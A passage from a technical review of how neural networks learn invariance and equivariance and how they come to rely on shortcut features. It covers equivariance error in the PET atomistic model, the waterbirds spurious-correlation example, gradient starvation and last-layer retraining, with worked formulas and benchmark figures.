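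The network with shared weights and the one trained on augmented data have nearly the same accuracy, but their saliency maps differ greatly. The augmented network also placed different orientations of the same digit far apart in its last hidden layer. Moskalev and colleagues conclude that it had learned separate features for each orientation. The change of 98.6 in the class scores is weaker evidence than the saliency comparison, which doesn't depend on the size of the scores, because scores can be large and variable without changing the predicted class.

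Separate features are a problem when the data drift. The invariance learned through augmentation deteriorated quickly as the test images moved away from the training distribution, while the invariance learned with the penalty persisted even under severe drift. Shared weights guarantee invariance on any input.

However, the penalty lowered accuracy by over six percentage points. With sideways shifts in place of rotations, the penalised network reached 93.1%, compared with 96.2% for augmentation alone. Moskalev and colleagues attribute the loss to the fact that a network can reduce its response to rotation by responding less to every change in the input.

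Their proof of this is for a linear network Wx. It shows that after the penalty is minimised, the largest singular value of W, which is the most W can stretch any input, is no higher than it was at the start. This is weak support, because the value could also stay the same. The penalty's gradient acts only along x − gx, much as the gradient of a nuisance input acts along only one direction. Their experiments are stronger evidence, because non-linear networks did become less sensitive. They set the penalty high enough to reach a saliency similarity of 0.95, and a weaker penalty might have reduced accuracy less.

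### Two measures of learned symmetry

Models of molecules and materials are a more demanding test because some of their outputs must rotate with the input. *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries* (Domina, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) studies the Point-Edge Transformer (PET), which takes the distances and directions between neighbouring atoms as input. These relative positions make PET exactly invariant to shifting the whole structure, but it has to learn how to handle rotations from randomly rotated training examples.

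The researchers measured the symmetry of an output by its equivariance error A. They rotate the input, run the model, rotate the output back, and calculate how much the results vary over the orbit:

A(f, x) = √( E_g‖f(gx)‖² − ‖E_g[ρ(g)⁻¹f(gx)]‖² ).

Here ρ(g) is the matrix that applies the rotation g to the output. For an energy, which should not change under rotation, ρ(g) is 1, and A² is the variance in the loss formula above. For a force, suppose the predictions for four orientations all point the same way once rotated back, with sizes 1.0, 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8. The average squared size is 1.02 and the square of the average size is 1, so A = √0.02, or about 0.14.

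A hidden layer has no prescribed ρ, so Domina and colleagues measure how much of its activity transforms in each possible way, labelled by angular order λ. Activity with λ = 0 stays the same under rotation, activity with λ = 1 turns like an arrow, and higher orders vary more rapidly with the angle. Each order also has a "pseudo" version, which behaves the same under rotation but has the opposite sign under inversion through a point. A pseudoscalar, for instance, changes sign between a left-handed molecule and its right-handed mirror image.

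For each type α, the character projection B is

B_α(t, x) = d_α² E_g‖E_h[χ_α(h⁻¹) t(hgx)]‖²,

where t gives the layer's activations, g and h both range over the group, d_α is the number of components in a quantity of type α, and χ_α(h) is the trace of the matrix that applies h to such a quantity. The average over h filters out every other type, much as one can isolate a single frequency in a sound. The values of B for all types add up to the layer's average squared activation, so dividing by this total gives each type's share.

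Reversing the sign of a number is a small example with only two types of activity: even, which stays the same, and odd, which changes sign. The character for the reversal is 1 for even activity and −1 for odd, and d is 1 for both. For x = 3, the hidden layer of the |x| network is (3, 0), and reversing the sign makes it (0, 3). The even part is half the sum of these two vectors, (1.5, 1.5), and the odd part is half their difference, (1.5, −1.5). Both parts have a squared length of 4.5, so half of the layer's activity depends on the sign.

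The readout weights (1, 1) cancel the odd part. With weights (1, 0.8), the odd part moves the output 0.3 above or below its average of 2.7, so A = 0.3.

### What PET keeps and what its readout removes

Domina and colleagues trained PET from scratch on MAD-1.5, a diverse collection of molecules and materials. The model predicted the energy of each structure, the force on each atom and the stress, which describes how a material pushes or pulls on its surroundings. It predicted forces and stresses directly. Deriving them from the energy would have tied their symmetry to the energy's and made the test less informative.

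For each test structure, the researchers divided A by the model's absolute error. The median ratio was 10% for energy, 31% for forces and 26% for stress. Even at 31%, A contributes little to the total error, because the two parts of the squared loss add. If A were 31% of a root-mean-square error averaged over orientations, removing A would lower that error by about 5%.

The energy output was almost purely scalar (λ = 0), but the last hidden layer was much less so. Before training, this layer had only low-order content. During training it developed a richer mixture of types, especially in the part that predicts forces, and kept it to the end. A significant fraction of that content had no use in the output. The readout is linear, so it can strengthen or weaken the types already present but not create new ones. It has to filter out the unwanted content, as the weights (1, 1) do in the |x| network.

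Training for symmetric outputs therefore increased the variety of orientation-dependent content just before the readout. Some of this content is necessary because forces have a direction. Neither B nor variance explained shows whether the output depends on the activity it measures.

PET learned the different symmetries at different times. For about the first 20 passes through the data, all of its outputs behaved mostly like scalars. The force output then abruptly began to behave like a vector, and the λ = 2 part of the stress appeared only after about 200 passes. For both parts of the stress, A rose from its starting value because the untrained model's stress predictions were close to zero and so trivially symmetric.

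The same problem appeared when the researchers trained PET on a single component of the electron density with λ = 8. PET's inputs contain only distances and directions, which have λ = 0 and 1, and the model never learned to construct the higher-order features it needed. After 2,000 passes it was predicting zeros, and A had fallen accordingly. Providing input features up to λ = 4 or 8 solved the problem, but features up to λ = 2 did not.

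PET also had difficulty learning a pseudoscalar computed from the shape of a small molecule. It made no progress for about 120 passes, then improved rapidly as pseudo content appeared in its hidden layers. Augmentation can provide examples of the symmetry a network's output should have, but the network must still be able to construct a quantity with that symmetry.

### Refitting the readout

If the last hidden layer contains unwanted orientation-dependent content, better readout weights might remove more of it. Domina and colleagues froze the rest of PET and chose new readout weights θ to minimise

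L = L_μ + γL_σ,

where L_μ is the squared prediction error averaged over orientations, L_σ is A², and γ sets the strength of the extra penalty. Since L_μ already contains A² once, this amounts to minimising the squared error of the average output plus (1 + γ)A². Both terms are quadratic in θ, so a single pass through the training data provides everything needed to calculate the best weights directly.

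The refit halved A for the scalar part of the stress while raising the prediction error by less than 1%. The model had started learning stress late, and this output had not fully converged. The other outputs improved only modestly, which suggests that training with ordinary augmentation had already produced nearly the best readout for the existing hidden layer.

Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties*, found similar limits when they used PET to predict how electrons shield carbon nuclei in nuclear magnetic resonance. Refitting the readout lowered A by only 2 to 11%. No linear readout can remove the rest without worsening the predictions, so any further improvement has to come from the hidden layers.

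Giving each type of output its own final hidden layer helped more, lowering A by 13 to 25% in the two larger models. Averaging the predictions of N separately trained models reduced A roughly in proportion to 1/√N, so four models roughly halve it but need about four times the compute.

### A near-zero score for the same kind of model

*Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (Hänseroth and Dreßler, October 2026) seems to contradict these results. The study tested 64 pretrained models of molecules and materials against mathematical properties that any correct energy function must have. On rotational equivariance, most models with built-in symmetry scored close to 1. Both PET models scored 0.000, as did the unconstrained models in the ORB and AllScAIP families.

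The explanation lies in the scoring formula. The researchers rotated clusters of 13 atoms in eight random ways and calculated

S = exp(−(d_E / 1 meV + d_F / 1 meV/Å)),

where d_E is the average change in energy and d_F is the average mismatch between the new forces and the rotated original forces. (A meV, or thousandth of an electronvolt, is a small unit of energy, and an Å is a ten-billionth of a metre.) A combined deviation of 0.1 gives a score of 0.90, a deviation of 1 gives 0.37, and a deviation of 5 gives 0.007.

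The formula does not include the model's prediction error. Suppose two models both have a force error of 50 meV/Å. One is exactly equivariant and scores 1. The other's forces vary with orientation by about 15 meV/Å, or 31% of its error, so it scores at most exp(−15), about 0.0000003. Their scores are at opposite ends of the scale, even though symmetry breaking contributes little to the second model's error.

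Domina and colleagues compare the asymmetry with the model's other errors, while Hänseroth and Dreßler compare it with a fixed tolerance of about 1 meV, so PET can pass the first test and fail the second. The studies also used different PET models and structures. Their metrics differ too, since A measures the deviation from an average over orientations, while d_E and d_F compare pairs of orientations, which typically gives values about 1.4 times as large.

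The score doesn't show how badly a model fails. Each published score is an average over ten chemical elements, so 0.000 means that the combined deviation was above 5 for every element, whether it was 6 or 600. Rounding in 32-bit arithmetic adds some deviation, but it can't explain scores this low, because several models with built-in symmetry use the same precision and score above 0.99.

Hänseroth and Dreßler suggest adding rotated copies to the training data of unconstrained models. PET already trains on randomly rotated structures, so this would help PET less than they imply.

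Architecture does not fully predict the score either. Two versions of EquiformerV2, which its designers describe as an equivariant transformer, scored 0.050 and 0.020. Built-in symmetry covers only the transformations the designer included. One eSEN model scored 0.977 for rotations but 0.035 on a mirror-symmetry test where PET-OAM-XL scored 0.301.

An absolute tolerance makes sense when a small systematic error could accumulate, for example by pushing a symmetric crystal out of shape as a program searches for its lowest-energy form. The relative measure is more informative for predicting the energies of varied molecules. Domina and colleagues cite earlier work in which simulations using PET were stable even though the model's symmetry is only approximate.

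The certification study does not show that a low equivariance score predicts a failed simulation. The most striking failure it reports came from a version of MACE, an architecture with built-in symmetry, that had been fine-tuned on a narrow data set. The model passed the rotation test to machine precision, but the sulphur crystal it simulated heated to nearly 2,000 K within 100 steps and then broke down completely.

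### The case for each approach

Speed and memory are the main practical arguments for unconstrained models. Many equivariant networks combine features with tensor products, which take steeply more time and memory as the highest angular order increases. Designers therefore often leave out the higher orders, which can leave a network unable to represent some quantities properly.

Abbott and colleagues showed this by fitting versions of MACE and PET to one structure of 64 gold atoms and testing them on 99 others. The targets were parts of the matrix that describes the electrons' energies, with orders up to λ = 6. MACE models that had to construct a required order from lower ones often did no better on the new structures than predicting zero. A MACE model with all the required orders succeeded, as did nearly all the PET models. The smallest PET was 1.7 times faster than a MACE model of the same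 size.

When predicting electron densities, the largest PET model fitted 14 times as many atoms into a graphics processor's memory as NequIP-L, an equivariant model. It was also more accurate and used about a third of the compute per atom, but this version had trained on a better-behaved form of the target than NequIP-L had. When both models trained on the same form, PET was nearly as accurate as NequIP-L on familiar kinds of molecules, but NequIP-L did better on unfamiliar ones.

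Elhag, Raja and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance*, tried to improve on augmentation with a method called TransIP. It adds the penalty

‖h(gx) − T(g, h(x))‖²

to the loss of an ordinary transformer, where h(x) is the hidden representation of a molecule and T is a small network trained to predict how rotation changes it. Moskalev and colleagues' penalty asked the output to stay the same. This one lets the hidden layer keep the orientation as long as it changes predictably, so it doesn't push the network to ignore its input.

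After five passes through a million molecules, TransIP's force error was 255 meV/Å, compared with 600 for the same transformer with augmentation alone. With four million molecules, the gap was narrower for the smallest models, at 147 for TransIP and 180 for augmentation, and their energy errors were nearly equal. For the largest models, the force errors were 58 for TransIP and 485 for augmentation. However, the augmented models became less accurate as they grew, which suggests that they needed longer training or different settings. Elhag and colleagues trained only TransIP for longer, so the comparison shows that TransIP learns faster, but not that it would still be more accurate if both were trained for longer.

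After 80 passes, the largest TransIP model was competitive with equivariant models on energy but behind them on forces:

| Model | Symmetry | Energy error (meV per atom) | Force error (meV/Å) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransIP, large | Learned | 1.60 | 14.70 |
| eSEN, small, energy-conserving | Built in | 1.89 | 11.10 |
| eSEN, medium, direct forces | Built in | 1.32 | 6.78 |
| GemNet-OC | Built in | 1.13 | 8.98 |

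It processed about 25,000 atoms per second, compared with 15,000 for a small eSEN model. Elhag and colleagues measured prediction error and the symmetry of the hidden representation, but did not report how much the predicted energies varied with orientation. These results therefore concern accuracy and speed more than output symmetry.

Built-in symmetry is exact, up to rounding, even on inputs unlike anything in the training data, where learned symmetry is least reliable. Abbott and colleagues used PET to predict the infrared and Raman spectra of over 7,000 molecules, and the predictions generally matched the reference spectra excellently. The few poor predictions mostly involved chemistry that was rare in the training data, and they depended on orientation more than ten times as strongly as the good ones. For one fluorinated molecule, the match ranged from 0.80 to 0.99 (1 would be perfect)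 depending on its orientation.

But exact symmetry would not have fixed most of these predictions. When Abbott and colleagues averaged the poor spectra over 24 random orientations, only one molecule improved appreciably, from 0.89 to 0.96. The predictions were poor because the model had not learned the chemistry, which also made it sensitive to orientation. A large change under rotation therefore suggests that a prediction is unreliable, and checking for it requires no reference calculation. Domina and colleagues saw the same pattern in a model that classifies points along particle tracks in a neutrino detector. The points whose class changed under rotation were mostly ones the model already classified unreliably.

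Learned symmetry still falls short most clearly for the electron density. For its components with λ = 3 and 4, A remained at least half as large as the rest of the error, even in the largest PET model. Increasing the model's size reduced A and the rest of the error by similar factors, so size alone did not make the asymmetry negligible. In the most accurate density models, the predicted electric dipoles also varied with orientation, by up to about half of the model's error on familiar molecules. Averaging over a suitable grid of orientations can restore the symmetry, but it multiplies the running time by the number of orientations, which removes much of an unconstrained model's speed advantage.

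## How a retained feature becomes a shortcut

The orientation of a molecule carries no information about its energy, so relying on it does not help a network. The background of a photograph, however, often predicts the label in the training data. A network that encodes such a feature can lower its training loss by using it, and is especially likely to do so if the feature is easier to learn than the one the designer intended.

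### When the background predicts better than the bird

Suppose a network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and its last hidden layer encodes two features. The intended feature is the bird's appearance, which gives the right label for 85% of images, whatever the background. The other feature is the background, which matches the label (water behind waterbirds, land behind landbirds) in 95% of the training images. The table shows the accuracy of using each feature alone.

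| Test images | Follow the bird | Follow the background |
|---|---|---|
| Same mix as in training | 85% | 95% |
| Background agrees with the label | 85% | 100% |
| Background disagrees with the label | 85% | 0% |
| Balanced, so that half agree | 85% | 50% |

If the two features' errors are independent, combining them is no more accurate than using the background alone. The background is right and the bird's appearance wrong in 0.95 × 0.15 = 14.25% of training images, and the reverse holds in 0.05 × 0.85 = 4.25%, so the background is right in 77% of the images where the two conflict. Following the background is therefore the most accurate rule for these data, so even a perfect learner would adopt it.

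The readout weights show the same thing. Let u be 1 if the bird looks like a waterbird and −1 if it looks like a landbird, and let b be 1 for water and −1 for land. The readout computes a score and answers "waterbird" if the score is positive. The weights that minimise the logistic loss, the usual loss for two classes, are ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73 for the bird and ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 for the background:

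score = 1.73u + 2.94b.

The weight on the background is larger than the weight on the bird, so the answer always follows the background. The hidden layer already encodes the intended feature, so refitting only the readout on balanced data is enough to raise accuracy on balanced data from 50% to 85%. The weight on the background becomes ln(0.5/0.5) = 0, and the weight on the bird stays at 1.73.

In this example, the network relies on the background because it is the better predictor. In many data sets, however, the intended feature predicts almost perfectly, and an ideal learner would ignore the background. Networks often rely on the background anyway, much as Hermann and Lampinen's networks favoured an easy feature over a harder but more predictive one.

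### Simplicity bias and gradient starvation

Simplicity bias is the tendency of networks to learn simple features over complex ones. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes an extreme form of it. The researchers trained networks on data in which a simple feature and several complex ones all predicted the label perfectly, then randomised some features in the test data. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other. The AUC stayed at 1.00, a perfect score, when they randomised all the complex features, but fell to about 0.5, no better than guessing, when they randomised only the simplest feature. The result held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks.

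Simple features are easy to define in artificial images but hard to define in general. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier work lacked a rigorous definition and so relied on partly synthetic data. They supply one, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

Gradient starvation explains how learning one feature can stop a network from learning another. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term to describe how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Under the logistic loss, each example's gradient is scaled by 1/(1 + e^γ), where the margin γ is the score if the correct label is "waterbird" and minus the score otherwise. If an untrained network gives every example a score of zero, this factor is 0.5 for all of them, and it shrinks as an example's margin grows.

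Suppose that the bird's appearance is now always right, but that the network learns the background first and gives it a weight of 2.94. The 95% of images with matching backgrounds have a margin of 2.94 and a pull of 0.05. The other 5% have a margin of −2.94 and a pull of 0.95. The two groups pull the background's weight in opposite directions with equal total force, so it stops growing. Both pull the bird's weight upwards, with an average force of

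0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095,

compared with 0.5 at the start. Half of what remains comes from the 5% of images that break the pattern. If only 0.1% of images broke it, the background's weight would settle at 6.9 and the pull towards the bird would be 0.002. With no exceptions at all, the pull would shrink towards zero.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrates the effect with points on a plane and a network with 500 hidden units. When no straight line separated the two classes, the network used both coordinates. After a slight shift of the points, one coordinate was enough to separate the classes, and the network ignored the other. Longer training, weight decay and a different optimiser did not change this.

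### A theorem about learning XOR

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that a similar process occurs in a non-linear network under ordinary training. Each input is a list of d numbers, all 1 or −1. The label is the XOR of the first two numbers, −x₁x₂, which is 1 when they differ and −1 when they match. The third number, x₃, is the spurious feature. It equals the label in a fraction 1 − λ of the examples (the majority) and has the opposite sign in the rest (the minority). The other numbers are random noise.

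The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and starts with small random weights. It trains both layers together by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a fresh batch of examples at each step. Four hidden units are enough to solve the task, since

½(|x₁ − x₂| − |x₁ + x₂|)

equals the label, and each absolute value needs two units, as in the |x| network.

The spurious feature has an advantage from the first step. Because x₃ predicts the label on its own, the gradient immediately pushes every hidden unit towards it. Neither x₁ nor x₂ predicts anything alone, so a unit receives a push towards XOR only to the extent that its random initial weights already point that way. In d dimensions, this makes the initial push smaller by a factor of about √d. Training then goes through these stages:

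1. In a very short first stage, each unit's weight on x₃ takes the same sign as the unit's output weight, if it did not have that sign already.
2. The weights on x₃ grow exponentially. The XOR weights can grow at a similar rate, but from a much smaller start. By the end of this stage, the network's answer almost always equals x₃.
3. For most of training, the majority examples have large positive margins, so their gradients fade. The weights on x₃ grow more slowly, and the growth of the XOR weights is suppressed exponentially.

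Margalit Glasgow had earlier shown how much data such a network needs to learn XOR when x₃ is random. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that roughly the same amount of data is not enough when the spurious correlation is strong. As d grows, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority. The XOR weights stay close to their tiny starting values, so the network never learns the intended feature, and a new readout would presumably have little to recover.

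The proof requires λ to be much smaller than 1/log d, so the minority's share of the data must shrink to zero as the inputs get longer. It also covers only a limited period of training. For a fixed minority share, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer simulations and a simplified calculation instead of a proof. In simulations with 100-digit inputs and a large enough minority, the weights on x₃ rose and then fell, and several hidden units learned XOR after about 500 steps. The network still encoded x₃, with some units specialising in XOR and others in the spurious feature, and little overlap between them.

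The simplified calculation follows a single unit. Its spurious weight settles at √γ*, where γ* = ln((1 − λ)/λ), the same expression that gave 2.94 in the bird example. The XOR weight then grows exponentially from its starting value w₀ and overtakes the spurious weight at time

τ = ln(√γ*/w₀) / (2λ(1 − λ)γ*),

where time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. With w₀ = 0.01, this gives 18 for a minority share of 5%, 59 for 1% and 404 for 0.1%. A network can therefore look permanently committed to a shortcut when it would have learned the intended feature with longer training, although few people would train it more than 20 times longer to find out.

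### Retraining only the readout

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found that the hidden layers of real networks usually do contain the intended feature, unlike in the extreme case of the theorem. One of their tests used Waterbirds, a benchmark of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In the standard version, the background matches the bird in 95% of the 4,795 training images, and only about 55 images show a waterbird on land. Researchers group such data by each combination of label and background, and report the accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy.

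Kirichenko and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on three versions of the data and tested each network on images with ordinary backgrounds and on the same kind of images with plain grey backgrounds.

| Matching backgrounds in training | Worst group, ordinary backgrounds | Worst group, grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The network that never saw a mismatched background misclassified most images in the worst-performing group. Yet it recognised birds on a grey background almost as well as the network trained on balanced data, so it had clearly encoded the birds' appearance. Pretraining on ImageNet, which includes many birds, partly explains this, but the researchers obtained similar results on other data without such pretraining.

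Their remedy, deep feature reweighting, is the refitting step from the bird example. They freeze the trained network and replace its readout with a new linear one, fitted on a small data set with equal numbers from each group. The table compares this with ordinary training and with Group DRO, which trains the whole network with extra weight on the groups where it does worst. Group DRO requires a group label for every training example.

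| Benchmark | Spurious feature | Ordinary training | New readout | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | Negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | Mention of a social group | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

These are worst-group accuracies. The new readout did about as well as Group DRO on three of the four benchmarks, without changing any hidden layer. Its average accuracy was lower on data with the same group proportions as the training set, for example 94.2% instead of 98.1% on Waterbirds. This is expected because the background helps predict the label on such data.

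A harder test joined two pictures into one image. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, which is easy to tell apart, and the bottom half showed a harder pair, such as a coat or a dress. When the top half matched the label in every training image, the networks scored 0% on the worst group, as extreme simplicity bias predicts. A new readout still recovered the intended feature with high accuracy when the bottom half showed digits or clothing, but not when it showed photographs of cars and lorries. When the top half mismatched the label in 1% of the training images, the new readout came close to the best achievable accuracy in all three versions.

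These results fit the theory reasonably well. The intended feature is missing when the shortcut is much simpler and has no exceptions, but the feature reappears when the shortcut has even a few exceptions.

Fitting a new readout helps less in some large-scale cases. Image classifiers trained on ImageNet tend to classify by texture rather than shape when the two conflict. After Kirichenko and colleagues fitted a new readout on images whose textures had been replaced, classification followed shape in 34.0% of such conflicts, up from 21.4%. Training the whole network on those images raised the share to 81.4%. The original network's hidden layers therefore seem to encode shape less usefully than they encode birds.

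### What the new readout leaves behind

Because the hidden layers stay frozen, the spurious feature remains exactly as decodable as before, and the new readout can only reduce the weight it gives to units that carry the feature. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) examines how the new readout uses those units on two datasets, Waterbirds and ISIC. ISIC is a collection of skin-lesion photographs in which coloured patches appear beside nearly half of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones.

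On average, the new readout gave zero weight to 65% of the last hidden layer's units on Waterbirds and 96% on ISIC, so it works by dropping units as well as reweighting them. Kirichenko and colleagues had included a penalty that drives weights to zero so that the readout would discard irrelevant features. Many of the discarded units may have been redundant rather than spurious, so the percentages don't measure how many units were spurious.

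Le and colleagues then looked at which parts of the image activated individual units. Some of the dropped units responded mainly to the patch, and some of the retained ones responded only to the lesion. Other retained units responded to the lesion when there was no patch, but to the patch when there was one. A linear readout cannot separate the two responses within a single unit, although it may cancel one of them by combining several units. These are selected examples, and Le and colleagues acknowledge that activation maps may not be accurate enough to settle the matter.

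Much of the gain on ISIC may come from balancing the two classes, since benign images had outnumbered malignant ones by more than seven to one. Accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch rose from 64.4% to 85.8% after retraining, but before retraining the classifier was no less accurate on malignant lesions with an added patch (65.0%) than on those without. Accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell from 94.3% to 77.7%, as expected if the new readout simply classified more lesions as malignant.

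In *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) tested the role of individual units more directly. They scored each unit in a ResNet-18 by how much of its activation map fell on the patch, then switched off those scoring above 0.7. This raised accuracy on the worst group, malignant lesions with a patch, only from 37% to 40%. Refitting the readout on balanced data raised it to 51%, and doing both raised it to 56%. Switching off the units should have helped far more if the patch's influence ran mainly through units devoted to it, so the rest of that influence probably passes through units that also carry useful information.

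Their plots of the last hidden layer are consistent with this. In the ResNet-18 trained on Waterbirds, the two kinds of bird formed separate clusters, but each cluster split by background. In a vision transformer, birds of different kinds on the same background tended to blend, even though the model classified about 99% of the training images correctly.

#### Too few labelled examples

A new readout also needs enough balanced data. Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how its performance depends on the number of labelled images per group. For ResNet-50 on ISIC, the new readout lowered worst-group accuracy from 33.5% to 20.6% with 25 images per group, but raised it to 58.4% with 100 and 73.0% with 200. ResNet-50's last hidden layer has 2,048 units, so a readout trained on 25 images per group, or 100 in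 total, can fit them in many ways. On Waterbirds, 25 images per group were enough to raise the same architecture's worst-group accuracy from 67.9% to 78.4%.

Ahsan and colleagues kept the original readout and altered the activations. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses the activations through a larger set of units, few of which are active at once. They then zeroed the 1% of units most correlated with the patch and converted the result back to activations. This reached 74.9% on ISIC with 25 images per group, but it did not always beat training a new readout. For AlexNet on Waterbirds with the same number of images, it reached 41.2%, while a new readout reached 58.4%.

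### Where in the network shortcuts arise

If shortcuts arose only in the readout, replacing it would remove them completely. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, tested whether they do by training different parts of a network on different data. They divided each network into six blocks of layers and trained some blocks on clean data, in which the nuisance feature was unrelated to the label, and the others on skewed data, in which it nearly always matched the label. They trained the blocks together, rather than transplanting finished blocks from one network into another, so that each block could adapt to its neighbours as in normal training.

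The measurements are differences in error on clean test images. For example, if a network's error rate were 10% after clean training and 30% after skewed training, the shortcut would have added 20 percentage points.

- Train the first three blocks on skewed data and the rest on clean data. If the error is 16%, the early blocks have caused 6 points of damage that clean later blocks could not repair. Tsoy and Konstantinov call this forgetting of the intended feature.
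- Train the first three blocks on clean data and the rest on skewed data. If the error is 18%, making the early blocks clean has removed 12 of the 20 points. They call this the early blocks' contribution to encoding the spurious feature.

They applied the method to four architectures and three data sets: Waterbirds, CelebA, and small photographs from CIFAR-10 with a handwritten digit blended into one corner. No single block accounted for the whole effect. When they measured the blocks one at a time, the contributions to encoding usually added up to more than 100%, and the contributions to forgetting usually added up to less than 100%. The effect of one block thus depends on what the others have learned, so one cannot simply divide the total effect among the blocks.

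In an analysis of progressively longer runs of blocks, starting from the input, the shallow layers contributed most to encoding the spurious feature, and the deep layers contributed most to forgetting the intended one. This suggests that last-layer retraining has a limit, because a new readout cannot restore what the deep layers have lost. But the pattern varied a great deal. Differences between data sets and architectures explained 87% of the variation in where encoding took place, so a remedy aimed at particular layers may work for one network and fail for another.

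### The angle between label and shortcut

Researchers have tried to use the geometry of a language model's hidden layers to judge whether a shortcut is dangerous. In *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, Singh (2026) fitted two linear probes to each layer, one for the label and one for the shortcut. The measure is the absolute cosine of the angle between the probes' directions, which is 0 when they are perpendicular and 1 when they lie along the same line.

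Singh fine-tuned two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. In one experiment, most negative reviews were in capitals and most positive ones in lower case. In another, most reviews began with "Speaker 1" or "Speaker 2" according to their label. A third used sentence pairs and a naturally occurring shortcut, the number of words the two sentences share.

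When capitals were the shortcut in 99% of training examples, accuracy on ordinary reviews was 49.0% for Llama and 60.2% for Gemma, compared with 93.2% and 91.8% without the shortcut. In a separate set of runs with more training data, the last-layer cosine between the capitals direction and the label direction was 0.28 for Llama and 0.23 for Gemma (angles of about 74 and 77 degrees). For the speaker labels, the cosine was below 0.01 in both models, although a probe could easily read the speaker. Singh concludes that a shortcut does harm when its direction aligns with the label's, and that being decodable is not enough.

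The speaker experiment casts doubt on the first half of that conclusion. At 99%, Llama scored about 30 percentage points higher on reviews with the speaker label than on reviews without it, even though the two directions were almost exactly perpendicular. The bird example shows how this can happen. The bird's appearance and the background are separate coordinates of the hidden layer, so their directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the cosine is zero. Yet the readout (1.73, 2.94) follows the background every time. The angle between the shortcut's direction and the readout is more relevant, and it is only about 30 degrees.

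Singh also added a penalty on the alignment during training. Accuracy on test data without the shortcut rose for the capitals and the shared words, but not for the speaker labels. The rise was exactly 10.0 points in all four successful cases, which is an odd coincidence, and each result comes from a single random seed, so the experiment needs repeating. Although a large alignment may be a useful warning sign, a model with a small alignment could still rely on a shortcut.

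### Looking for shortcuts without group labels

To fit a new readout, someone must first identify the shortcut and label examples of it. *ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) uses the network's own mistakes instead. Its name refers to a set of held-out examples, and the method does not decode any named feature. If a network classifies both a waterbird on water and a landbird on water as "waterbird", something the two images share must be driving the answer, which rules out the kind of bird.

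The method works as follows:

1. Collect held-out examples on which the network is confident. For each class, put together those it correctly assigns to the class and those it wrongly assigns to it.
2. Find a small number of directions in the last hidden layer such that the readout still gives the same answers when it receives only the part of the activations that lies along them. A penalty keeps this part close to the full activations.
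3. Retrain the readout to classify the full activations correctly while making it perform badly on that part alone.

Zheng and colleagues report that this makes networks more robust on a range of data sets. The method depends on mistakes that reveal the shortcut, so it can do little if the held-out data contain no exceptions to the shortcut. It also can't distinguish mistakes caused by a shortcut from those caused by real similarity between classes. If two species look alike, the network's mistakes will share features of the birds themselves, and the method may suppress useful features.

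### When a retained feature is harmless

A network can encode a nuisance feature, and even give it some weight, without making more mistakes. O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, trained small networks to recognise squares, ovals and hearts in images where the shape's position was correlated with its identity. When position matched the label in about 60% of training images, the last hidden layer showed traces of position that were absent without the correlation, yet accuracy on a test set with no correlation was slightly higher. Accuracy dropped only at stronger correlations, eventually to near chance.

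The bird example gives the same result. If the background matched the label in 60% of training images, its best weight would be ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. This is smaller than the bird's weight of 1.73, so the background would never change the network's answer. But the network's confidence would be 89% when both features indicate the same label and 79% when they don't. That difference is harmless if only the answer matters, but not if someone acts only on predictions above, say, 85% confidence.

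A shortcut with a larger weight is a risk whenever the data change. The rule that follows the background is right as often as the background matches the label. If the share of matches falls from 95% to 90%, the rule is still more accurate than the intended feature, the bird, at 85%, and a test on the new data would not raise concern. Below 85%, the shortcut becomes worse than the bird, but the network's training accuracy doesn't show where that threshold is. The risk depends on how far the correlation might shift in use, which can't be determined from the training data alone.

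Even a feature with zero weight can become a shortcut when someone changes the readout. Developers often reuse a network's frozen hidden layers and fit a new readout for another task. If the background matches the new labels in 95% of their examples, the new readout will again give it a weight of about 2.94, whatever weight it had in the previous readout. The shortcut can also return when someone repairs a network by last-layer retraining and then updates it on ordinary, unbalanced data. Removing the background from the hidden layer would prevent this, but it would also make the layer useless for any task in which the background is the right answer.

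## Measuring invariance by transforming the input

Researchers can directly measure how much a network's output depends on a nuisance feature by changing only that feature in the input and comparing the outputs. They just need to be able to run the network, although access to the hidden layers makes the comparison more informative.

### The orbit test

The test has four steps:

1. Choose the transformations and how often to draw each one, for example rotations by a uniformly random angle.
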